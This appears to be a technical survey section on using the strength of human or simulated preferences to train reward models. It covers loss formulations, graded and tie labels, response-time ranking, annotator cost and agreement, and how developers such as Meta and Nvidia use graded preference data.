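These experiments keep the same pairs of answers and add how strongly the judge preferred the better one. If this detail is redundant, adding it should not improve the reward model or the policy trained with that model. Removing comparisons can show that a dataset has more judgments than training needs, but not whether each judgment should contain more detail.

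The willingness-to-pay study measured the strength of preferences with cardinal judgments, which raised a small model's Arena-Hard win rate. Other researchers have used information that is easier to collect, such as ties, response times, agreement among annotators and grades like "slightly better".

### How strength enters the loss

Let $\Delta = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ be the gap between the two rewards, and suppose the judge prefers $A$. The ordinary loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training widens the gap however weak the preference was. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to make the loss depend on the strength of the preference.

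| Method | Loss when the judge prefers $A$ | Example values, from strongest to weakest preference |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | $-z\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $z$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1 |

Suppose a developer gives "slightly better" a soft label of $z = 0.75$. The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two answers equally. It falls to its minimum of 0.56 at a score gap $\Delta$ of about 1.1, where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.75$, and rises to 0.80 at a gap of 3. Training therefore narrows a gap of 3, whereas the ordinary loss would widen it.

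Adding a margin to the loss or scaling the loss never narrows the gap between two responses' rewards. With a margin of 3, a gap of 2 gives a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.13, so training widens the gap much faster. Scaling the loss by 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times.

All three methods require the developer to choose a number for each grade. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn thresholds that divide the possible values of $\Delta$ into intervals, one for each grade. If the interval for a grade runs from $a$ to $b$, the probability that the judge chooses it is

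$$\sigma(b-\Delta)-\sigma(a-\Delta).$$

Suppose "better" covers gaps from 1.5 to 3, "significantly better" covers everything above 3, and the actual gap is 2. The judge says "better" 35% of the time and "significantly better" 27% of the time. In the other 38% of cases, the judge gives a weaker grade or prefers the other answer. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible. It also needs a penalty on large thresholds, because once every grade fits, doubling all the rewards and thresholds would lower the loss without changing any predicted grade.

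### Two, three or five levels

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, analyse soft labels under the assumption that if a share $p$ of the population would prefer $A$ to $B$, the labels for that pair must average $p$, whatever the number of levels. If 70% of people prefer $A$ and there are two levels, 70% of the labels must be 1 and the rest 0. With a third level of 0.5 for a tie, 40% of the labels could be 1 and 60% could be 0.5, which also averages 0.7.

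The average is the same in both cases, but the labels with three levels have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.21 for binary labels. This leaves less noise for the reward model to fit by mistake.

Liu and colleagues express this advantage in terms of Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can match pure noise. It is computed by giving every training example a random plus or minus sign, finding the model whose losses best match the signs, and averaging the closeness of that match over many draws. The higher the complexity, the more a good result on the training data may be due to luck. Liu and colleagues prove that the complexity is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones, and never higher with the exact share $p$ than with graded labels. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement.

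They also prove that the expected loss is the same for any number of levels. Under their assumption, binary labels would therefore lead to the same reward model as graded ones if data were unlimited, and grades only reduce the number of comparisons needed to reach it.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on the roughly 77,000 pairs in the Skywork preference dataset. A simulated labeller, built from a 27-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the share $p$ for each pair. They turned these shares into labels with two, three or five levels and trained two small models on each kind. The table gives the average RewardBench accuracy over five runs and the variance of the labels when $p$ is 0.7.

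| Labels | Variance at $p=0.7$ | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.21 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 0.06 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 0.02 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 0 | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie to the binary labels raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma, and using the exact share added about one more point. The tie therefore accounted for two thirds to three quarters of the total gain. On new pairs from the training dataset, where accuracy was already about 93%, the exact share improved on binary labels by at most about half a point.

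These diminishing returns depend on the loss. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama with a hinge loss, which stops widening a gap once it reaches a set size, the third level added only 0.4 points and the fifth added another 0.4. The largest gain, 1.4 points, came from replacing five levels with the exact share.

The benefit of grades also depends on how much the judges disagree. The 27B model originally gave most pairs shares close to 1, and a binary label is almost exact when 99% of people agree. Liu and colleagues divided the model's score differences by about 6.7 to create more disagreement, because two existing datasets of graded preferences contain many weak ones. Without this step, the binary labels would have been much less noisy, and the benefit of grades would probably have been smaller.

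Each reward model trained on the same number of pairs, but a graded label from this labeller is far more informative than a binary one. At a share of 0.7, one three-level label has the same variance as the average of 3.5 people's votes, and matching a five-level label would take more than ten people. The graded labels are this precise because the labeller knows the exact share and rounds it up or down at random. A person knows only their own preference and may be wrong about other people's.

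The strength of a preference can also differ from the share of people who hold it. Nearly everyone might slightly prefer an answer without a spelling mistake. The share is then close to 1, but annotators who say "slightly better" would produce a label of 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. This would fit their assumption, but annotators would then be predicting other people's choices instead of stating how much the difference matters to them.

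### Ties

Liu and colleagues also fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties, again with simulated labels.

| Share of ties | Llama, new pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, new pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
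| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Including some ties in the training data slightly improved accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, the changes were small and inconsistent. Training only on ties failed, as one would expect, because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

The reward models in the 75% row had a quarter as many decisive comparisons as those in the 0% row, but were about as accurate. Either the ties made up for the missing comparisons or the missing comparisons were redundant. Training on the same 8,192 decisive comparisons without the ties would distinguish between these explanations. Redundancy is plausible, since about 10,000 pairs were usually enough when Shen and colleagues trained reward models on parts of larger datasets.

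Ties had a much larger effect on the size of the reward gaps than on accuracy, and the size of the gaps matters when a policy trains on the reward. Liu and colleagues measured how far each reward model's predicted probabilities were from the labeller's, using a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With 25% ties, this loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma.

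### Thresholds learned from human grades

Afsharrad and colleagues used HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets in which people graded comparisons on a seven-level scale, from −3 for "significantly worse" to 3 for "significantly better". They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset, using learned thresholds or one of the three older methods. The following accuracies are averages over the six combinations of model and dataset.

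| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, best version | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Scaling | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

Learned thresholds had the highest average, but they came first in only seven of the twelve comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run, so a lead of one or two points could be due to chance. Soft labels, which worked well in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, came last with human grades and hand-picked values of $z$.

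All four methods use the grades, so comparing them doesn't show whether knowing the strength of a preference helps. To test this, Afsharrad and colleagues compared a reward model with learned thresholds to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which uses only which response was preferred. Both were trained from Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2. The Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly and the threshold model 282, or 35% fewer. This is the study's best evidence that human grades improve accuracy, though it covers only one language model and one dataset.

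They also report that the average wrong gap fell from 3.83 to 0.50, and conclude that the threshold model is rarely confident when it is wrong. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps the rewards small, while nothing limits the rewards of the Bradley–Terry model in the same way. If one model's rewards are all seven times as large, its average wrong gap will be too. A fair comparison would first put both models' rewards on the same scale.

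The threshold model can also predict the grade. On HelpSteer3's validation data, it chose the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. A random guess among seven levels would come within one level at most 43% of the time. On HelpSteer2's test set of 448 pairs, the model was exact 30% of the time and within one level 73% of the time. Fitting thresholds to finished reward models from the older methods produced predictions that were exact at most 16% of the time and within one level at most 49% of the time, so learning the thresholds during training improved accuracy considerably.

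However, the exact grade may not matter much for ranking answers. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every HelpSteer2 training label up or down one level, without going past the ends of the scale. RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered it to 75.7%. They present the first result as evidence of robustness to errors, but it also suggests that much of the detail in seven levels is redundant by this measure. The shifted labels never reversed the direction of a preference, and they still separated strong preferences from weak ones on average.

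The binary reward model learned from the same pairs but without the grades. Afsharrad and colleagues did not compare the cost of collecting the two kinds of label or train a policy on the learned rewards.

### A distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts levels on each answer instead of on the comparison. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability that $A$ beats $B$ is then the chance that a rating drawn for $A$ is higher than one drawn for $B$:

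$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s)\sum_{t=1}^{s-1}p_B(t).$$

If $A$ gets a 6 or an 8 with equal probability, and $B$ gets a 5 or a 7, then $A$ wins in three of the four equally likely combinations. A wide distribution can mean that the model's estimate for an answer is uncertain, or that annotators disagree about the answer.

The basic version trains on ordinary pairwise comparisons, which don't record the strength of a preference. With a 32B model, it scored 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than the Bradley–Terry loss on every benchmark. The gain came from the different loss and required no extra labels.

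A second version adds a label of "bad", "normal" or "good" for each answer and trains the model to put its ratings in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. These labels resemble the quality classes in R4. They also give some indication of the strength of a preference, because the ratings of a good answer and a bad one should differ by at least 4. For general data, an AI system supplied the labels and people made simple corrections. Adding the labels lowered the average over four benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.3 points for three model sizes and raised it by 0.7 points for the largest. Accuracy improved by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark of answers with a checkable result, but fell on RewardBench at every size. The paper attributes the mixed results to noise in the labels.

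More careful manual labels worked better on 31,000 role-playing examples. Each reward model trained on these examples and an equal number of general comparisons without quality labels. The table shows the share of new role-playing pairs that each model then ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.8% |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 75.3% |
| Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model | 74.4% |
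| The same, with quality labels | 75.8% |

The quality labels added 1.4 points to the ordinal model, but this put it only half a point above Bradley–Terry with a margin. Its advantage was larger on three other measures, such as whether the highest-scoring answer was "good", but those measures use the same three classes as the added training labels, so they favour a model that has learned the classes. All these gains are in the accuracy of the reward model. The version with quality labels also needed more annotation than plain Bradley–Terry, because someone had to classify the answers as well as compare them.

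### Ranking comparisons by strength

A judge who can't put a number on a preference may still know which of two preferences is stronger. In the earlier example of the drug dose and the birthday poem, comparisons of the answers could not show which language model was better overall. If the judge also says that the preference about the dose is stronger, the model that gave the better dose answer is better overall. Ranking answers doesn't determine how much better one is than another, but ranking enough pairs of answers by the strength of the preference between them can, up to the choice of scale.

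*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train reward models. It sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest preference using a signal such as response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Some people are always faster than others, so it ranks each annotator's comparisons separately. It uses only the order of the response times, not their lengths.

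Let $s_i$ be the predicted reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers in the comparison ranked $i$-th strongest. The probability of a whole ranking of $k$ comparisons is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{s_j}}.$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model with comparisons in place of answers. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. Including it makes the method learn which answer is better as well as which preferences are stronger. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so comparisons without a strength signal can go into the same dataset.

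Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with simulated choices and response times. It matched the Bradley–Terry model's results with 61 to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times made the results much worse, so the gain came from the timing information. The method also beat a regression that predicted response times directly. That regression did worse than Bradley–Terry because it didn't allow for differences in speed between annotators.

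To check whether a reward model has learned distances, they use a measure called the Pearson distance correlation. It is the correlation, over random pairs, between the true reward gaps and the predicted ones, both taken without their signs:

$$\mathrm{Corr}\big(|r(A)-r(B)|,\;|\hat r(A)-\hat r(B)|\big).$$

Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 5. A reward model that scores them 1, 2 and 3 orders them correctly, but over the three pairs its distances have a correlation of only 0.69 with the true ones. A model that scores them 5, 4 and 0 orders every pair wrongly, but its correlation is 1 because all the distances are right. The correlation therefore needs to be read together with accuracy, which measures order. Calculating the correlation also requires the true rewards, which are known only in simulations. ResponseRank improved both measures in the synthetic tests, so learning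 distances also helped the reward model order new pairs.

The language-model test used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers and also said whether their preference was slight or clear. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with 30 different splits of the data and tested them on RewardBench 2. They tried three signals of strength:

- Agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry. It matched the final Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs.
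- Stated strength raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant ($p=0.41$).
- Response time did poorly. The annotators also had to rate categories and write justifications, so the recorded times probably reflected much more than the choice itself.

Part of the benefit on familiar data came from the loss itself. On new pairs from MultiPref, even random strength rankings did better than the main Bradley–Terry baseline, which had probably overfitted after three passes through the data. On RewardBench 2, only informative signals helped.

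Kaufmann and colleagues also trained policies in four control tasks, three with simulated robots and one in highway driving. A simulated labeller answered 5,000 queries and ranked them by the difference in true return. The reward models were generally more accurate than Bradley–Terry models trained on the same queries, and the policies tended to achieve higher returns. But with five runs per task, the differences were often within the confidence interval. The evidence that preference strength improves the final policy is therefore weaker than the evidence that it improves the reward model.

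### The cost of the extra detail

In these experiments, the binary baselines usually had the same pairs as the methods that used strength, but the annotation costs weren't necessarily equal. If graded labels achieve the same result with 30% fewer pairs, they save money only if each pair costs less than $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$ times as much to label. With the savings in ResponseRank's synthetic tests, the limit would be between 1.2 and 1.6 times.

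Labellers in the willingness-to-pay study reported that stating a value took only slightly longer than choosing an answer, so asking people how strong their preferences are may be practical. But in MultiPref, where people stated whether a preference was slight or clear, the gain from adding strength was too small to distinguish from chance.

Agreement gave a clear gain, but measuring it takes several judgments per pair. A developer who already has them, as in MultiPref, doesn't need to collect more. Otherwise, collecting four judgments for 70% of the pairs takes 2.8 times as many judgments as collecting one for every pair. The experiment doesn't show whether four judgments of one pair are more useful than single judgments of four different pairs.

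## What annotators can supply and what developers collect

Graded labels help only if annotators can give them consistently and reasonably quickly. Consistency seems to be the bigger problem. Annotators appear to spend most of their time reading, so recording more about a preference adds little time, but they often disagree about the extra detail.

### Time per judgment

The time a judgment takes depends mainly on what the annotator has to read or watch. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) averaged just under a minute to judge the helpfulness or harmlessness of a chatbot conversation. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), annotators typically needed 7 to 11 minutes to choose between two answers about a long video, even though the interface could underline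 the differences between the answers. With three annotators per pair, each paid $8.23 an hour, labels for 152 pairs cost about $700 in wages.

The format of the judgment seems to matter less. The researchers in the caption study expected comparisons to be quicker than ratings but found no significant difference. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators judged pairs of long answers to difficult questions about a document. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. It took 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons on a checklist. This is close to the extra 6 to 10% that labellers reported for stating their willingness to pay. Spoken explanations added far more time in *PERSONAJUDGE*, where evaluators who talked through their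 reasons spent about five more minutes on each item, roughly five times as long as the judgment itself.

These studies did not measure how long people take to rank several answers. If reading takes most of the time, ranking four answers should take about twice as long as comparing two, but it gives six pairs instead of one. That would favour rankings like InstructGPT's, as long as annotators can keep four answers in mind.

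CH-Wang and colleagues also tested whether the marked passages improved training. They had Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, and then trained it to prefer each version to the one before. Four people compared the resulting models. The model trained on 277 ordinary comparisons had an Elo rating of 1465, and the one trained on 277 rewriting steps had 1620, which corresponds to winning about 71% of comparisons between the two. Training on all 1,303 steps raised the rating only to 1634. Besides the annotators' marks, the rewrites themselves contributed to the improvement by giving the model better answers to learn from. The ratings are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 4 to 247 points for the gap between the best model and the one trained on ordinary comparisons.

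### Agreement between annotators

Researchers often measure agreement with statistics such as kappa and alpha, which are 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. CH-Wang and colleagues report 0.47 for the choice of the better answer, which means two annotators agree on about 74% of pairs if each answer wins half the time. *PlaylistEval* reports 0.78, or about 89% of pairs.

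The difference in agreement probably comes from how the pairs were chosen, since both groups used the same format, a choice between two answers. Each pair in *PlaylistEval* had an answer that was meant to win, and the majority picked it in 147 of 152 cases, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues used two ordinary answers from the same model. Agreement figures from separate studies are therefore a poor guide to which format is more reliable.

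Their annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. This doesn't mean that they disagreed about them, since nobody had to mark every fault.

A better test of formats has people judge the same kind of material in both ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five annotators judged the aesthetic quality of images. All five gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs but the same score to only 5.7% of images. However, comparisons had three possible answers and ratings had five, so annotators answering at random would be unanimous on 1.2% of comparisons and 0.16% of ratings. Both results are about 35 times the chance rate. The caption study also reports higher agreement for comparisons than for ratings, and its participants found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous.

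High agreement doesn't guarantee that people are judging the right thing. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people's preferences identified the better output more reliably than their scores on a rubric (a list of criteria). But under one assumption about the influence of length, about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that association may be legitimate, since a better answer can need more words. Still, annotators who all favoured length would agree with each other and give the reward model misleading data.

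### Comparing and scoring

Comparing options can be more accurate than scoring them, but the advantage depends on how far apart the options are. When Yu's two language-model judges assessed descriptions of lunar landings with nearly the same true return, scoring, comparing and ranking were all close to chance. When the returns clearly differed, comparing or ranking was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring.

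Much of this advantage seems to come from the many ties between scores. The stronger model, for instance, gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. Its scores ordered the untied pairs correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 66% for its rankings of all pairs. For the weaker model, the figures were 63% and 64%. The untied pairs were probably easier, so scoring is not as good as these figures suggest, but the models lost a good deal of accuracy by giving different landings the same score.

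A stronger model doesn't necessarily give better scores, either. The stronger model ranked the descriptions 1.4 points more accurately than the weaker one but scored them 1.8 points less accurately. People may use a scale quite differently from models, so the 10 to 15 points are not an estimate for human annotators.

### What limited attention does to labels

A pair can be hard to judge because the options are nearly equal or because the difference between them is hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates these two cases with a model in which the log-odds of choosing one option over the other are

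$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the judge would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention the judge gives to the pair, and $\eta$ is a bias unrelated to reward, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. Setting $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0$ gives the Bradley–Terry model. If there is no bias and $\beta$ is close to zero, the choices split about evenly even when $\Delta$ is large, and a reward model trained on them learns to score the options equally.

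In the lunar landing example, a language model was the judge. The first descriptions left out the lander's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a violent crash. Policies trained on its labels crashed every time. When Yu added the missing details, the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes rose from 74% to 78%. It stayed at 53% on crashes with nearly equal returns because they differed so little.

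Low attention also makes each label much less informative. In Xing's model, as $\beta$ falls, the information a label gives about $\Delta$ falls with the square of $\beta$. To identify the better option with 95% reliability, a learner needs at least 4 labels if $\beta\Delta$ is 1, and at least 325 if the judge is a tenth as attentive. Even unlimited labels would determine only the product $\beta\Delta$, not the size of the difference. This supports the earlier objection that judges' errors may depend on how noticeable a difference is rather than how much it matters.

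Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, but the difference between $B$ and $C$ is the easiest to see. Judges prefer $A$ to $B$ 60% of the time, $A$ to $C$ 60% of the time and $B$ to $C$ 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these win rates gives $B$ the highest reward, because its large lead over $C$ outweighs its narrow loss to $A$. A developer who kept only the majority's choice for each pair would get the right ranking, but would need several labels per pair to find the majority.

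Uneven attention should also produce cycles. Xing looked for them in 15,001 human votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance ($p = 0.008$). This is evidence of real cycles in human votes, but their effect is small, since the best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes also combine many people and prompts, so the cycles may come from disagreement between groups instead of limited attention.

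Response times might help developers tell close pairs from pairs with a hidden difference. Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, making 31,854 choices in total. Each choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer. The response time gave 0.035 bits about how much closer, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

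People also differed greatly in how well they saw the same gap. According to the fitted curves, at the smallest gap the least sensitive participant would choose the closer bar 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. It is doubtful that response times are as useful for long texts, since they did poorly in the language-model test of ResponseRank.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

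For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and graded preferences for the same prompts and answers. Three to five annotators per prompt rated each of two answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie.

Annotators were instructed to use "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting and "much better" for cases such as a correct answer against an incorrect one. If two answers were otherwise equal, they were supposed to prefer the shorter one, so some slight preferences may reflect this rule instead of the annotator's own taste.

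The raw grades agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa (which penalizes large disagreements more heavily) of 0.49. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar grades for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which even these grades were more than two points apart, and the 22% in which the average grade rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.88, which they take as a sign of reliable data.

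But these filters would raise agreement among any annotators. If three people graded every pair at random, kappa would be about 0.86 among the pairs that passed both filters. Only 25% of pairs would pass, however, compared with roughly 70% for the real annotators, so the real annotators were not guessing. The raw figure of 0.49 better reflects how consistently people grade preferences.

The graded preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, perhaps partly because annotators had rated the answers just before comparing them. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Converting ratings into preferences would turn all these pairs into ties. In early experiments by Wang and colleagues, Bradley–Terry models trained on converted ratings did comparatively poorly.

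Converting preferences into ratings also loses information, because a preference doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. A reward model trained on ratings usually gives scores within the range of its labels, here 0 to 4, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The best model trained on preferences gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

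Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label. The table gives their RewardBench scores.

| Training labels | Preferences alone | Ratings first, then preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of preference only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Strength as a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Strength as scaling | 92.7 | 93.7 |

A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, so ratings and graded preferences were about equally useful when the loss made good use of the grades. Adding preferences without their strength to the ratings did not improve the score, while adding them with the loss scaled by strength raised it by 0.7 points. These gaps are small, because RewardBench has 2,985 questions and a score of 93% therefore has a standard error of about half a point.

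The strength of preferences made no measurable difference when Wang and colleagues trained a policy directly on them with DPO. The three versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The choice of training algorithm mattered far more. With the best reward model, PPO reached 58.6 and REINFORCE, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 85.0.

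The annotators also wrote reasons for their preferences, but these did not improve accuracy. A model trained to write a justification before choosing an answer scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the better answer.

### What developers do with the detail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of released language models, describes a similar way of collecting preferences. At each turn of a conversation, annotators compared answers from two models and rated the chosen one significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They sometimes improved the chosen answer, which gave a ranking of three answers. For conversations that used tools such as a search engine, they compared single messages so that Meta could learn about each tool call separately.

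According to Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's training treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the others. Meta's report supports this. The reward model and DPO both trained only on pairs in which the chosen answer was "significantly better" or "better". Meta also removed the margin that Llama 2 used in its reward-model loss, because it helped less as the dataset grew, and the description of DPO includes no term for preference strength. The reward model trained on all the preference data available at the time, while DPO trained mainly on the latest batches.

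The four levels were still useful because Meta used them to remove pairs with similar answers. If annotators had recorded only which answer was better, Meta would have needed another way to find those pairs.

Meta's choice shows that the remaining distinctions were not worth using in its pipeline, but they may still carry information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using the grades as a margin did no better than using ordinary preferences alone, but using them to scale the loss seemed to help. If grades mainly reduce the number of comparisons needed, as Liu and colleagues argue, a developer with less data than Meta might have had more reason to use them.

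Other developers have also collected more detail than they used. In his book chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert notes that Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, which Anthropic reduced to a binary label for training. He says developers commonly train on relative judgments and often keep ratings only as additional information.

He also says that a smaller contract for human data might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. Developers can expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. Preferences work best when they concern answers from the current family of models, which limits how much developers can save by reusing old comparisons as their models change.

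Some kinds of data are hard for people to supply. For tasks with very long documents, Meta relied mainly on training examples written by earlier versions of Llama 3, because reading them was too tedious for annotators. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human preference data and use AI feedback or existing reward models.

Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data for the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The developers of OLMo 3 disclosed how they made their preference pairs, but this doesn't show what other developers do.

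The largest recently released human preference datasets are Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* and its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). A reward model trained on the newer dataset's English data raised Llama 3.3 70B's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, while one trained on the older dataset raised it to 80.7. Anyone can download such a reward model, so a team that collects no human preferences may still rely on those collected by others.
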